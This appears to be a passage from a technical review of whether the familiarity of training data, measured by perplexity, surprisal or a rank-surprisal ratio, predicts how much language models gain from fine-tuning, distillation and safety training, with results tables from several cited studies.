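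| Method | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 69.4% | 63.4% | 66.9% |
| Few-shot score, questions with documents | 31.3% | 27.6% | 31.7% |
| Learned predictor | 24.7% | 27.3% | 24.7% |

Perplexity did even worse on pairs with a large difference in performance, where the other two methods did best. Because its error rate was near 70%, perplexity was still informative. On commonsense reasoning, always picking the variant with the *higher* perplexity would have been right about as often as using the few-shot score.

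The scores that Zeng and colleagues publish for each variant suggest that this reversal came mainly from differences in learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. All 50 variants come from further training of the same model, and 70 pairs differ only in learning rate. Excluding three ties, the variant with lower perplexity did better on commonsense reasoning after fine-tuning in only 11 of 67 pairs, or 16%. For example, among variants trained to continue a given opening passage, raising the learning rate tenfold increased perplexity from 2.54 to 2.62 but also raised the commonsense score from 70.0 to 73.6. Another 30 pairs differ only in the mixture of training data. Excluding one tie, the variant with lower perplexity did better in 11 of 29, which is below half but could easily be chance.

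The training objective is therefore only part of the explanation. The learning rate affected perplexity and the response to fine-tuning in opposite directions, producing a strong correlation between them without either causing the other. A different set of models might show the opposite pattern. Zeng and colleagues also did not measure perplexity on the fine-tuning responses, so the result does not refute the idea that familiarity with those responses helps. It does show that a difference in pretraining can easily overwhelm the effect of familiarity when models are compared.

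The length of pretraining can have a similar effect. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model, after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. The proposed explanation is that long pretraining makes a model's abilities more sensitive to any change in its weights. Longer pretraining normally lowers perplexity on ordinary text, so the model with lower perplexity would be the one that responds worse to fine-tuning.

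Perplexity predicts performance after fine-tuning better when the models vary widely in size. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, separately for each of 24 benchmarks. Among the base models, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted performance afterward. Fine-tuning also made the rankings on different benchmarks more similar. The average Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. After fine-tuning, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores.

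That factor is probably general ability, which tends to grow with model size and the amount of pretraining. A 14-billion-parameter model predicts almost any text better than a 70-million-parameter one and also learns most tasks better. The result is therefore compatible with that of Zeng and colleagues, who held size constant. Their setting is closer to the comparison of the DeepSeek model with Qwen3-8B. Those two models are similar in size, but one gained nearly eight times as much from STAR-1 as the other.

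General ability doesn't seem to determine how much a model gains from safety fine-tuning. The R1-distilled models in *STAR-1* achieved almost the same share of their possible improvement regardless of size. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt also limit their claim about perplexity before fine-tuning to base models, whereas most of the models in the safety experiments had already been instruction-tuned or distilled.

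### Perplexity as one feature among many

In TuneAhead, Luo and colleagues started with more than 50 properties of the data and of the first 100 training steps, and kept the 24 most useful, including perplexity. They don't report perplexity's separate contribution, but it is not among the most influential features they name. Those are the stability of the loss during the first 100 steps, how little the loss rises after small random changes to the weights, and the shares of outliers and near-duplicates in the data.

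Comparing whole methods gives a rough idea of what perplexity misses. Each method predicted a run's final MMLU score for the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Method | Typical error (points) | Predictions within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 6.58 | 32.8% |
| All 14 features of the data, including perplexity | 3.50 | 49.3% |
| Speed at which the loss falls in the first 100 steps | 3.33 | 67.5% |
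| Scores of small models, with or without data features | 2.11 | 85.8% |
| All 24 features | 1.47 | 95.1% |

How fast the loss fell predicted the outcome about twice as accurately as perplexity did. Unlike a score computed before training, a short trial run reflects how the model responds to the data, including whether the learning rate is suitable. For a small safety dataset, however, a 100-step trial would be longer than the training itself. In that case, a developer could fine-tune the model and measure its safety directly, so a familiarity score would be most useful for screening many datasets or models.

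Luo and colleagues built their datasets from public instruction data by sampling, restricting the subject and adding up to 20% incorrect labels, among other changes. Incorrect labels should raise perplexity and lower the final score, so part of the 0.92 correlation may arise because perplexity detects bad data. Safety datasets have usually passed a filter for safe responses, so differences in perplexity between them are less likely to come from outright errors.

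Some runs made models much worse. One model scored 20.2% on MMLU after fine-tuning, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Luo and colleagues traced the failure to unstable training and to duplicates and outliers in the data. A lower learning rate, other optimizer settings and cleaner data raised the score to 48.7%. In such cases, predicting the final score largely means predicting how much ability the model will lose.

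A model can also be familiar with the content of an answer as well as its wording. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) sorted factual questions into five levels according to how well a model had already mastered the answers. It reports on five models fine-tuned with different amounts of data from each level, with three runs per experiment. At every level, the models answered questions from memory best after training on 240 examples, and more data tended to make them worse. With 1,920 examples, their performance varied considerably depending on how well the answers in the training data had already been mastered.

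This suggests that familiarity matters more as training goes on and has more chance to disturb what the model has already learned. Safety datasets of around 1,000 examples fall between those two amounts. But the number of examples is a crude measure of how much training changes a model, because the learning rate, number of passes and response length also matter.

### From benchmark scores to refusals

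Harada and colleagues explain their law mostly in terms of avoiding damage to the model. They examined how OLMo-7B represented questions from the ten datasets before and after fine-tuning. Training on some datasets, such as two parts of FLAN, made questions from the other datasets harder to tell apart in the model's final layer. They suggest that this blurring makes the model lose earlier abilities, so they recommend low-perplexity data, which keep the model closer to its original state. The evidence for this mechanism is mixed, because training on Magicoder caused the same blurring but still improved scores on a wide range of tasks.

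If familiar data mainly protect existing abilities, the result is most relevant to the loss of reasoning ability during safety training. Harada and colleagues' benchmarks cover mathematics, coding and knowledge, which safety researchers also test to measure that loss. Several safety results are consistent with familiar data reducing it. DeepSeek32B lost little reasoning ability after training on traces from its own teacher's family, and rewriting safety data in a model's own words improved that model's reasoning scores. In both cases, there was much less evidence of an extra safety gain.

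There is less reason to expect the law to hold for safety gains. A base model has usually seen a lot of mathematics and code, and fine-tuning teaches it to use those skills to answer questions, so the training response generally has the same aim as the model's own best attempt. But a model that tends to comply with harmful requests gives high probability to the beginning of a helpful answer. For that model, the harmful response may well be the most familiar, and safety training has to make it do something else.

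Developers can avoid that problem by discarding unsafe responses before they compute perplexity. Even then, the safe responses with the lowest perplexity may be the ones that come closest to complying, such as DeepSeek-R1's wavering traces. A similar conflict is much less likely with arithmetic problems, where a familiar style of working seldom leads a model to the wrong answer.

The starting models also differ in safety training. Harada and colleagues' models had none, while Granite and Qwen3 had already learned to refuse many requests. Low perplexity on refusals could mean that an aligned model has little left to learn, or that a base model can refuse but seldom does. The same score would then go with a small gain in the aligned model and a large one in the base model. None of the 12 benchmarks tests refusal, so results from the thousand fine-tuned models can't show whether this happens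 unless someone also trains their starting models on safety data.

Zeng and colleagues' results suggest a different predictor to try in that experiment. Their few-shot score predicted fine-tuning gains much better than perplexity did, and it measures whether a model can do a task when shown examples, regardless of which wording the model finds likely. For safety, a researcher could put a few harmful requests with safe responses into the prompt and count how often the model then refuses new harmful requests. The DeepSeek model already passed a related test when it refused almost every request in StrongREJECT after an empty trace. Running both tests on Granite before any training would show whether it can also refuse harmful requests under these conditions.

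## Teachers, students and the capacity gap in distillation

In distillation, a student model trains on responses that a teacher model writes, as with STAR-1 and SafeChain. Research on reasoning has repeatedly found that a student can learn less from a much stronger teacher than from a weaker one. Researchers call this the capacity gap. One possible cause is that a strong teacher's text may be unfamiliar to a weak student, which then assigns it very low probability.

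Researchers first noticed the gap in an older form of distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. The usual explanation was that a small network copies a large one poorly because it can't represent everything the large one computes. One remedy was to train a medium-sized network first and use it to teach the small one. In language model distillation, the student usually learns only from text the teacher writes. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* that the older analyses depend on the teacher's full probabilities, so they don't carry over directly to learning from text.

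### Short traces for small students

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for a capacity gap in reasoning. The study fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned students on teachers' solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. One comparison used two 32-billion-parameter teachers, one writing short solutions and the other long reasoning traces. The other used a 3-billion-parameter teacher and a 72-billion-parameter teacher. The table gives each student's average score on five mathematics tests.

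| Student | Short traces | Long traces | Small teacher | Large teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.5 | 15.8 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
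| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.1 | 32.5 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 58.2 | 53.3 | 57.6 |

Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short traces, and every larger student did better with long ones. The small teacher was better only for the three students with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, while both 3-billion-parameter students did slightly better with the large teacher.

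Li and colleagues suggest that small students learn best from data close to their own distribution, a version of the familiarity idea. They also found that a student's knowledge of the subject matters, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics had a smaller gap than a general model of the same size. Training on long traces or a large teacher's solutions mostly changed the ranking of stylistic words such as "wait" and "But".

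However, one result in the table counts against the idea that students simply learn best from familiar text. The small teacher was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, so the student of that size trained on its own correct solutions, the most familiar source possible. Some safety methods also train a model on its own outputs. The student scored 39.4, about the same as with the 72-billion-parameter teacher and four points lower than with short traces from a 32-billion-parameter model.

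The proposed remedy was to mix one long trace with every four short ones. This raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score to 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short traces alone and 40.3 for long traces alone. Mixing large-teacher and small-teacher solutions in the same proportion gave 45.8.

### Students that were better before training

Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated these comparisons for the Qwen students and added the scores from before distillation, which the original study had left out. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse, so the comparison between teachers mainly measured how much worse each had made it.

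This also casts doubt on the mixing remedy. The student trained on the mixed data in larger batches, so it received only a tenth as many weight updates as it did with the large teacher's solutions alone. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used the same batch size for the large teacher's solutions, the student did at least as well as with the mixture. However, they tested a 7-billion-parameter student, and the original study found no capacity gap at that size, so mixing could still help a smaller student. Unequal numbers of updates could also distort comparisons of safety datasets, since a dataset may seem to preserve reasoning only because the model received fewer updates.

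They also objected that the original study kept only problems both teachers solved, which removes the extra examples a stronger teacher can provide. Their other objection was that it included students larger than their teachers, although distillation is usually meant to make a smaller model.

Their own experiment used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. They chose the 15 tasks on which the teachers beat the untrained students by more than 30 points on average, so that the students had something to learn. Each teacher contributed all the training examples it solved, up to 150 per task. The table averages the published scores for the 15 tasks. The "before" scores cover all the examples in each task, while the other scores cover only held-out examples.

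| Student | Before | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

Kajitsuka and colleagues looked for tasks on which the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students but lost that advantage as student size increased. When they compared teacher sizes, 8 of the 11 tasks on which distillation worked showed this pattern. When they compared trace lengths, only 2 of the 10 tasks on which distillation worked showed it. They conclude that the capacity gap is real but does not consistently dominate, and that a much stronger teacher is usually the better choice.

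The smallest student did better with the smaller teacher on eight of the 11 tasks and on average. The case against long traces is weaker, since they were slightly better at every size. But this was a mild test of long traces, because the students that learned from them wrote only about 340 to 450 tokens per answer, far fewer than reasoning models usually write on hard mathematics. Results on individual tasks are also noisy, since each task had about 100 test questions and most results came from a single training run.

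Much of the large teacher's advantage came from providing more examples. For instance, on a task about closing brackets, it solved 90 of the training problems and the small teacher solved 49. When the data was limited to problems both teachers had solved, students averaged 65.7 with the small teacher and 64.3 with the large one. Safety datasets often have a fixed size, such as the 1,000 examples in STAR-1, so a stronger teacher wouldn't have this advantage there.

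### Eleven teachers and the middle of the scale

Neither study shows how familiar the training data was to each student. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, measured this in a much larger experiment. They had 11 reasoning models write traces for the same 5,000 mathematics problems. These teachers came from six developers and ranged from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They then trained five base models on each teacher's traces and repeated each of the 55 pairings with three separately generated sets of traces.

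The table shows the results for one student, Qwen2.5-7B, ordered from the most familiar traces to the least. The score is the student's average on four mathematics tests after training. The last column is explained below.

| Teacher | Average surprisal (nats) | Score after training | Rank-surprisal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 47.6 | 3.09 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 48.3 | 3.09 |
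| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 52.0 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.75 | 51.8 | 2.94 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 50.0 | 2.95 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.80 | 45.0 | 3.02 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.82 | 52.0 | 2.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 47.3 | 3.00 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 1.13 | 35.2 | 3.47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.24 | 40.7 | 3.69 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 42.7 | 3.83 |

Traces with intermediate surprisal gave the best results. The most familiar traces, with a surprisal of 0.55, gave a score of 47.6, those at 0.65 gave 52.0, and the least familiar, at 1.36, gave 42.7. This is roughly what one would expect if a model learns little from very familiar text and has difficulty learning from very unfamiliar text.

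But a middling surprisal does not guarantee a good result. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same surprisal, yet their traces led to scores nearly five points apart. Among the three least familiar teachers, scores rose with surprisal.

Those three teachers also wrote much shorter traces, averaging about 2,600 to 3,800 tokens, compared with 8,800 to 13,100 for the others. The poor results could therefore be due to the traces' length as much as their unfamiliarity. Yang and colleagues favour unfamiliarity as the explanation, pointing to the abrupt, unusual phrasing in GPT-OSS-20B's traces.

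The strongest teachers often did not produce the best students. DeepSeek-R1, the largest of the 11 teachers, ranked second for Llama-3.1-8B but seventh for Qwen2.5-7B, so how well a teacher's data work depends partly on the student. But some teachers worked well or badly for every student. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, for example, produced the lowest score for all five.

### Improbable tokens that rank highly

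To find data that are neither too familiar nor too strange, Yang and colleagues combine surprisal with rank. The rank of a token is its position when the model's possible next tokens are sorted from most to least probable. If r is the rank and s the surprisal, the score for a trace is:

rank-surprisal ratio = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

A low ratio is meant to indicate good training data. Ranks above 100 count as 100, because differences among very unlikely tokens mean little.

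A token can be improbable and still rank highly when the model puts most of the probability on another token. Suppose a model gives "So" a probability of 0.90 at the start of a sentence and "Wait" a probability of 0.04, with every other token lower. "Wait" has a surprisal of 3.22 but a rank of 2, so its ratio of rank to surprisal is 0.62. By the 1 − p rule, training on "Wait" produces a large update, but toward a token the model already ranks second.

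The ratio is worse for tokens at either extreme. "So" has a rank of 1 and a surprisal of only 0.11, for a ratio of 9.5. Training on it would teach the model almost nothing. A token with a probability of 0.001 and a rank of 40 has a ratio of 5.8. Training on it would change the model a lot, but toward something that fits poorly with what it has learned.

Dividing the total rank by the total surprisal also gives very little weight to tokens that are almost certain. The surprisal of such a token is near zero, so its own ratio is enormous. Averaging the ratios of individual tokens gave scores in the tens of millions.

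#### A simulated student

Yang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simulated student whose predictions mix two patterns, a main one with 80% of the probability and a secondary one with 20%. Within each pattern, token probabilities follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 2.3, so a few tokens are common, most are rare, and the most common one gets about 70% of the pattern's probability.

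If the two patterns have different top tokens, the main pattern's top token has an overall probability of 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56, and the secondary pattern's has 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14. The main pattern's second most likely token has only about 0.11, so the secondary pattern's top token ranks second overall, even though it is only a quarter as probable as the first.

The researchers drew 10,000 tokens from each of four sources. The last column divides the average rank by the average surprisal.

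| Source of tokens | Average probability | Average surprisal | Average rank | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pattern | 0.41 | 1.38 | 2.49 | 1.80 |
| Secondary pattern | 0.10 | 2.73 | 4.31 | 1.58 |
| Unrelated pattern | 0.08 | 4.73 | 11.57 | 2.45 |
| The student's own mixture | 0.35 | 1.67 | 2.93 | 1.75 |

Text from the secondary pattern has the lowest ratio. Surprisal alone can't single out this text, because surprisal is lowest for the main pattern and highest for the unrelated one. But the simulation assumes that text from the secondary pattern teaches best, so it shows only that the ratio can identify such text, not that the text helps.

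Real traces show the same contrast. In a GPT-OSS-20B trace, the clipped phrase "Check no extra trick" contains a word that ranked 1,414th among Qwen2.5-7B's predictions. Nemotron-Super wrote ordinary sentences, and in one of them nearly every word was the student's top prediction.

### How well the ratio predicts

For each student, Yang and colleagues ranked the 11 teachers twice, once by the ratio and once by the student's score after training. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the average correlation over the five students, ignoring the sign of each.

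| Measure of the traces | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Rank-surprisal ratio | 0.86 |
| Trace length and counts of words such as "check" and "perhaps" | 0.65 |
| Average rank | 0.59 |
| Trace length | 0.53 |
| Average surprisal | 0.49 |
| Teacher's own test performance | 0.23 |

The correlation for the ratio was at least 0.82 for every student. For plain surprisal, it ranged from 0.24 for Qwen3-14B to 0.70 for Qwen2.5-3B. More familiar traces tended to work better, consistent with what Harada and colleagues found for perplexity. But surprisal predicted results slightly worse than trace length, which doesn't require the student to measure.

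Two other results are reasons for some caution about the ratio. First, it is sensitive to the limit on ranks. The average correlation fell to 0.70 when the limit was 50 instead of 100, or when there was no limit, though it was 0.82 with a limit of 500. Second, the correlation was still 0.79 when the researchers used Qwen3-14B to compute the ratio for every student. Most of the ratio's predictive power therefore seems to come from differences between traces that matter to all these students, and only a little from how well a trace matches a particular student.

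A selection experiment gives stronger evidence than the correlations do. Each problem had 33 candidate traces, three from each teacher. For each student, the researchers built several 5,000-example datasets, one for each rule for choosing a single trace per problem. Averaged over the five students, the score was 44.0 with random selection, 45.1 with the lowest-surprisal trace and 51.3 with the lowest-ratio trace. Selecting the most familiar (lowest-surprisal) trace was thus little better than selecting at random, and slightly worse for one student.

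Part of the ratio's success came from finding a generally good teacher. Between 45% and 77% of the traces it selected came from QwQ-32B, which was among the four best teachers for every student. If each student had trained only on traces from its best single teacher, the average would have been 50.7, almost as high as with the ratio. But finding that teacher by trial would have taken 11 training runs per student, while computing the ratio requires no training.

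#### Ranking students for one dataset

The ratio compares datasets for one student, but the STAR-1 puzzle is about which students gain from one dataset. The scores that Yang and colleagues publish for every pairing allow this comparison too. For example, these are the five students that trained on Magistral-Small's traces:

| Student | Average surprisal | Rank-surprisal ratio | Score after training |
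|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.41 | 3.30 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.45 | 3.16 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 3.09 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 | 3.05 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 3.02 | 22.8 |

Ranking the students by surprisal gives the correct order, which the ratio reverses. Surprisal also ranks the students correctly for each of the other ten teachers.

This probably reflects general ability at mathematics rather than familiarity, much as general ability probably explained why perplexity ranked models of very different sizes well. The scores are final results, not gains, so they don't show which student learned the most. The 11 perfect rankings are also far from independent, since each puts the same five students in the same order.

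### Teaching students to reason about safety policies

Safety researchers have also tested many pairings of teachers and students. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) studied deliberative alignment, the method behind STAR-1. The teacher is given a safety policy, and the student trains on the teacher's responses without it. The study used the larger collection of about 41,000 requests from which STAR-1 was drawn.

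Six of the seven teachers were R1-distilled models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the seventh was QwQ-32B. The six students were instruction-tuned models that normally answer without a reasoning trace: four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 1B, and Gemma 3 1B. Pathmanathan and Huang removed the teachers' unsafe responses before training.

The table shows the attack success rate in percent, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, for three of the teachers.

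| Student | Before | R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | R1-distilled Qwen 7B | R1-distilled Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.8 | 14.5 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.6 | 22.3 | 21.2 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.5 | 19.3 | 20.8 | 12.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | not given | 17.6 | 24.6 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.7 | 17.3 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.0 | 17.5 | 17.7 | 9.1 |

Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training requests, but their students were not consistently safer. Replacing the smallest Qwen teacher with Llama 8B more than doubled Gemma's attack success rate but roughly halved that of the largest Qwen student. Each change had the same direction on all three test sets, so no single ranking of these teachers would be right for both students.

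Familiarity only partly predicts these results. Llama 3.2 1B did best with the Llama teacher, whose writing is probably more familiar to it. But so did the largest Qwen student, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student did slightly better with the Llama teacher than with the Qwen teacher of about its own size. Gemma was unrelated to any of the three teachers, yet its results with them ranged from 17.6% to 37.1%. Measuring the surprisal of each teacher's traces under each student would show whether the Llama teacher's traces were unusually improbable under Gemma.

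As in the reasoning experiments, the "before" column matters because scores taken only after training would not show how much the student improved. Two of the teachers improved Llama 3.2 1B by only about one to two points, and they made it slightly less safe on WildJailbreak, one of the three test sets.

The choice of teacher also affected the students' other abilities. The largest Qwen student was about equally safe with either Qwen teacher, but it scored 44.2 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after learning from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and 68.4 after learning from the 7-billion-parameter one. A strict capacity gap would predict the opposite, though a large student is also the least likely to have trouble with a stronger teacher.

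#### Unsafe behaviour left over from the student

Pathmanathan and Huang argue that much of the remaining unsafe behaviour comes from the student's original model. They sampled eight responses to each harmful request. Many requests that had produced an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time, which suggests that the students could often refuse but did so unreliably.

They then compared each trained student with the same model before distillation. When the student wrote an unsafe response, its next-token probabilities tended to be closer to the original model's than when it wrote a safe one. Its internal representation of the response's last token was also closer to the original's. This suggests that the student wrote unsafe responses because training had changed it too little, not because it had learned them from the teacher.

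The evidence also has a simpler explanation. If training mainly taught the student to reason about policies and refuse, any response that does neither will resemble the original model's, regardless of what caused that response. Under either explanation, training left some of the existing tendency to comply in place, which fits the earlier point that the harmful answer may be the most likely one for a compliant model.

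The proposed remedy is to sample eight responses and keep the one whose last-token representation differs most from the original model's. This lowered attack success by 28% to 35% on average across the three test sets.

Pathmanathan and Huang also tried keeping the response with the lowest perplexity. That raised attack success by 8% to 32%, while choosing at random made little difference, so the responses the trained students assigned the highest probability were more often unsafe. This result is about the students' own output, not their training data, but it is another reason to doubt that low perplexity identifies good safety data.

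### Applying the ratio to safety data

Yang and colleagues trained only on mathematics and tested on mathematics and GPQA's science questions. They expect the rank-surprisal ratio to work for other kinds of text but leave that to future work. A model that usually complies but has refusal as its second choice would give the first word of a refusal a low probability but a high rank. A small safety dataset should have the most effect in this case. The ratio is attractive for safety data because it would favour that word, whereas under surprisal alone the word would count against the data.

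The rest of the response could easily hide this signal. Once a stock apology starts, the model can probably predict most of the remaining words. Each of those words adds 1 to the total rank and almost nothing to the total surprisal, which makes the ratio worse. In a trace of several hundred tokens, the decision to refuse may occupy only a few. A useful version of the ratio for safety might therefore cover only the opening tokens, or the point in the trace where the model decides whether to comply.

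The six kinds of safe response that Zhang, Loye and colleagues compared would be a good first test of the ratio. If it is useful for safety, it should rank the prompted DeepSeek-R1 traces above the unprompted ones for Qwen3-14B. For the DeepSeek model, it should also rank GPT-4o's template traces above the unprompted ones, even though GPT-4o is an unrelated teacher.

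## Safety data written by the model itself

The most familiar safe responses a model can train on are those it wrote itself. Comparing them with another writer's responses to the same requests is close to an experiment on familiarity, because the starting model, its tokenizer and its room for improvement stay the same. In most studies that made this comparison, models lost less reasoning ability when they trained on their own text. The evidence that they also became safer is weaker, because the two sets of responses usually differed in content as well as authorship.

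### Learning the style along with the decision

Only a few tokens in a safe response decide whether the model complies. The rest are phrasing, formatting and habits of reasoning, and supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token. If another writer produced the response, many of the phrasing tokens are improbable under the model, so by the 1 − p rule they get the largest updates. The model then learns the other writer's style along with the refusal. This can damage its reasoning, because it uses the same weights to solve mathematics problems.

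When a model writes its own safety responses, it already finds the phrasing probable, so more of the training update should go to the tokens that lead to the safe answer. This suggests that training on these responses would harm the model's reasoning less than training on responses from another source. It would also make the model safer only if learning another source's style interferes with learning to choose the safe answer.

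### The closest safe distribution

*ThinkSafe* makes the idea precise with a short proof. For a given request, let p(y) be the starting model's probability of response y, and let α be the total probability of all its safe responses. Training should replace p with some distribution r that produces only safe responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far r is from p:

KL(r ‖ p) = Σ r(y) × ln(r(y) / p(y))

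It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. One candidate for r is the model's own distribution restricted to its safe responses, which is what remains after sampling from the model and discarding everything unsafe:

p⁺(y) = p(y) / α for safe y, and 0 for unsafe y

For every safe response, p(y) = α × p⁺(y). Substituting this into the divergence gives:

KL(r ‖ p) = Σ r(y) × ln(r(y) / (α × p⁺(y))) = −ln α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

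The first term is the same for every r, and the second is zero only when r equals p⁺. So the model's own restricted distribution, p⁺, is the closest safe distribution, at a distance of −ln α.

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 80% of the time, gives refusal A 15% of the time and refusal B 5%. Then α is 0.2, and the smallest possible distance is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats.

| Training target | Refusal A | Refusal B | Distance from the model |
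|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own safe responses | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.61 |
| A teacher that prefers B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.16 |
| A dataset that contains only B | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |

All three targets are perfectly safe. The extra distance of the last two comes entirely from a different choice of wording.

The proof does not show that the closest target teaches safety best. *ThinkSafe* also proves that a model which fits its target closely enough will be safe more often than before, but this is equally true of a teacher's filtered responses. The theoretical advantage of self-written data is that it helps preserve the model's other abilities. On a harmless request, restricting the model to accepted responses changes its expected score on any test scaled from 0 to 1 by at most 1 − α, which is small when the filter accepts nearly everything.

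### Some safe answer or one particular answer

The quantity α is the probability that the model gives any safe answer, while perplexity measures the probability of one particular written answer. α can therefore be high even when the model is very unlikely to produce that particular answer.

A refusal can have lower perplexity under a model that rarely refuses than under one that almost always does. Suppose model A refuses 99% of the time but spreads its refusals evenly over a million wordings, while model B refuses 1% of the time and always uses the same one of those wordings. If that wording is 20 tokens long, its perplexity is about 2.0 under A and 1.26 under B.

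α hardly affects the perplexity of a long reasoning trace. An α of 0.2 adds 1.61 nats to the total surprisal of a safe response drawn from the model. Over 400 tokens, that is 0.004 nats per token, which raises the perplexity by 0.4%. Almost all the rest of the perplexity reflects how predictable the writing is.

*ThinkSafe* reports that Qwen3-1.7B's self-written safety data had a perplexity of 1.55 under the starting model, compared with 7.35 for the STAR-1 dataset. Part of that gap comes from the sampling settings, which favoured the model's most likely tokens and so made the text more predictable than its ordinary output. Despite STAR-1's higher perplexity, training on it left the model's average reasoning score almost unchanged, at 65.0 compared with 64.9 before.

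### Filtered responses and prompted responses

Qwen3-8B did not become safer when it trained on its own responses with no other help. *ThinkSafe* took the model's responses to SafeChain's requests and applied SafeChain's filter, which keeps a request only if all five responses to it are judged safe. The model's average failure rate across three tests of harmfulness and one of needless refusal rose from 19.6% to 21.3% after training.

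The filter explains much of this. A request that the model answers safely with probability α passes it with probability α⁵, which is 59% when α is 0.9 and 0.03% when α is 0.2. The model therefore trained mostly on requests it already handled well. Sampling each request until one safe response appeared would have kept the hard ones, and would have taken five tries on average when α is 0.2.

The main method in *ThinkSafe* gets safe responses to hard requests by adding an instruction that calls the prompt harmful and tells the model to refuse. Llama-Guard then removes any unsafe responses. The model trains on the rest without the instruction, along with its ordinary responses to harmless requests. The table compares this method with training on two datasets from outside teachers. Harmfulness is the average percentage of harmful responses on three tests, and reasoning is the average score on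 four.

| Model | Harmful before | After SafeChain | After STAR-1 | After own responses | Reasoning before | After SafeChain | After STAR-1 | After own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.6 | 60.4 | 48.4 | 37.4 | 45.0 | 39.9 | 41.7 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6 | 49.6 | 30.6 | 22.5 | 64.9 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 | 41.5 | 24.9 | 5.8 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 74.6 | 77.2 |
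| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 38.9 | 18.3 | 5.6 | 76.1 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 67.0 | 61.0 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 52.2 | 57.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 57.9 | 50.5 | 49.9 | 39.2 | 69.2 | 69.3 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 52.0 | 44.4 | 14.1 | 24.9 | 67.7 | 64.1 | 64.5 | 67.6 |

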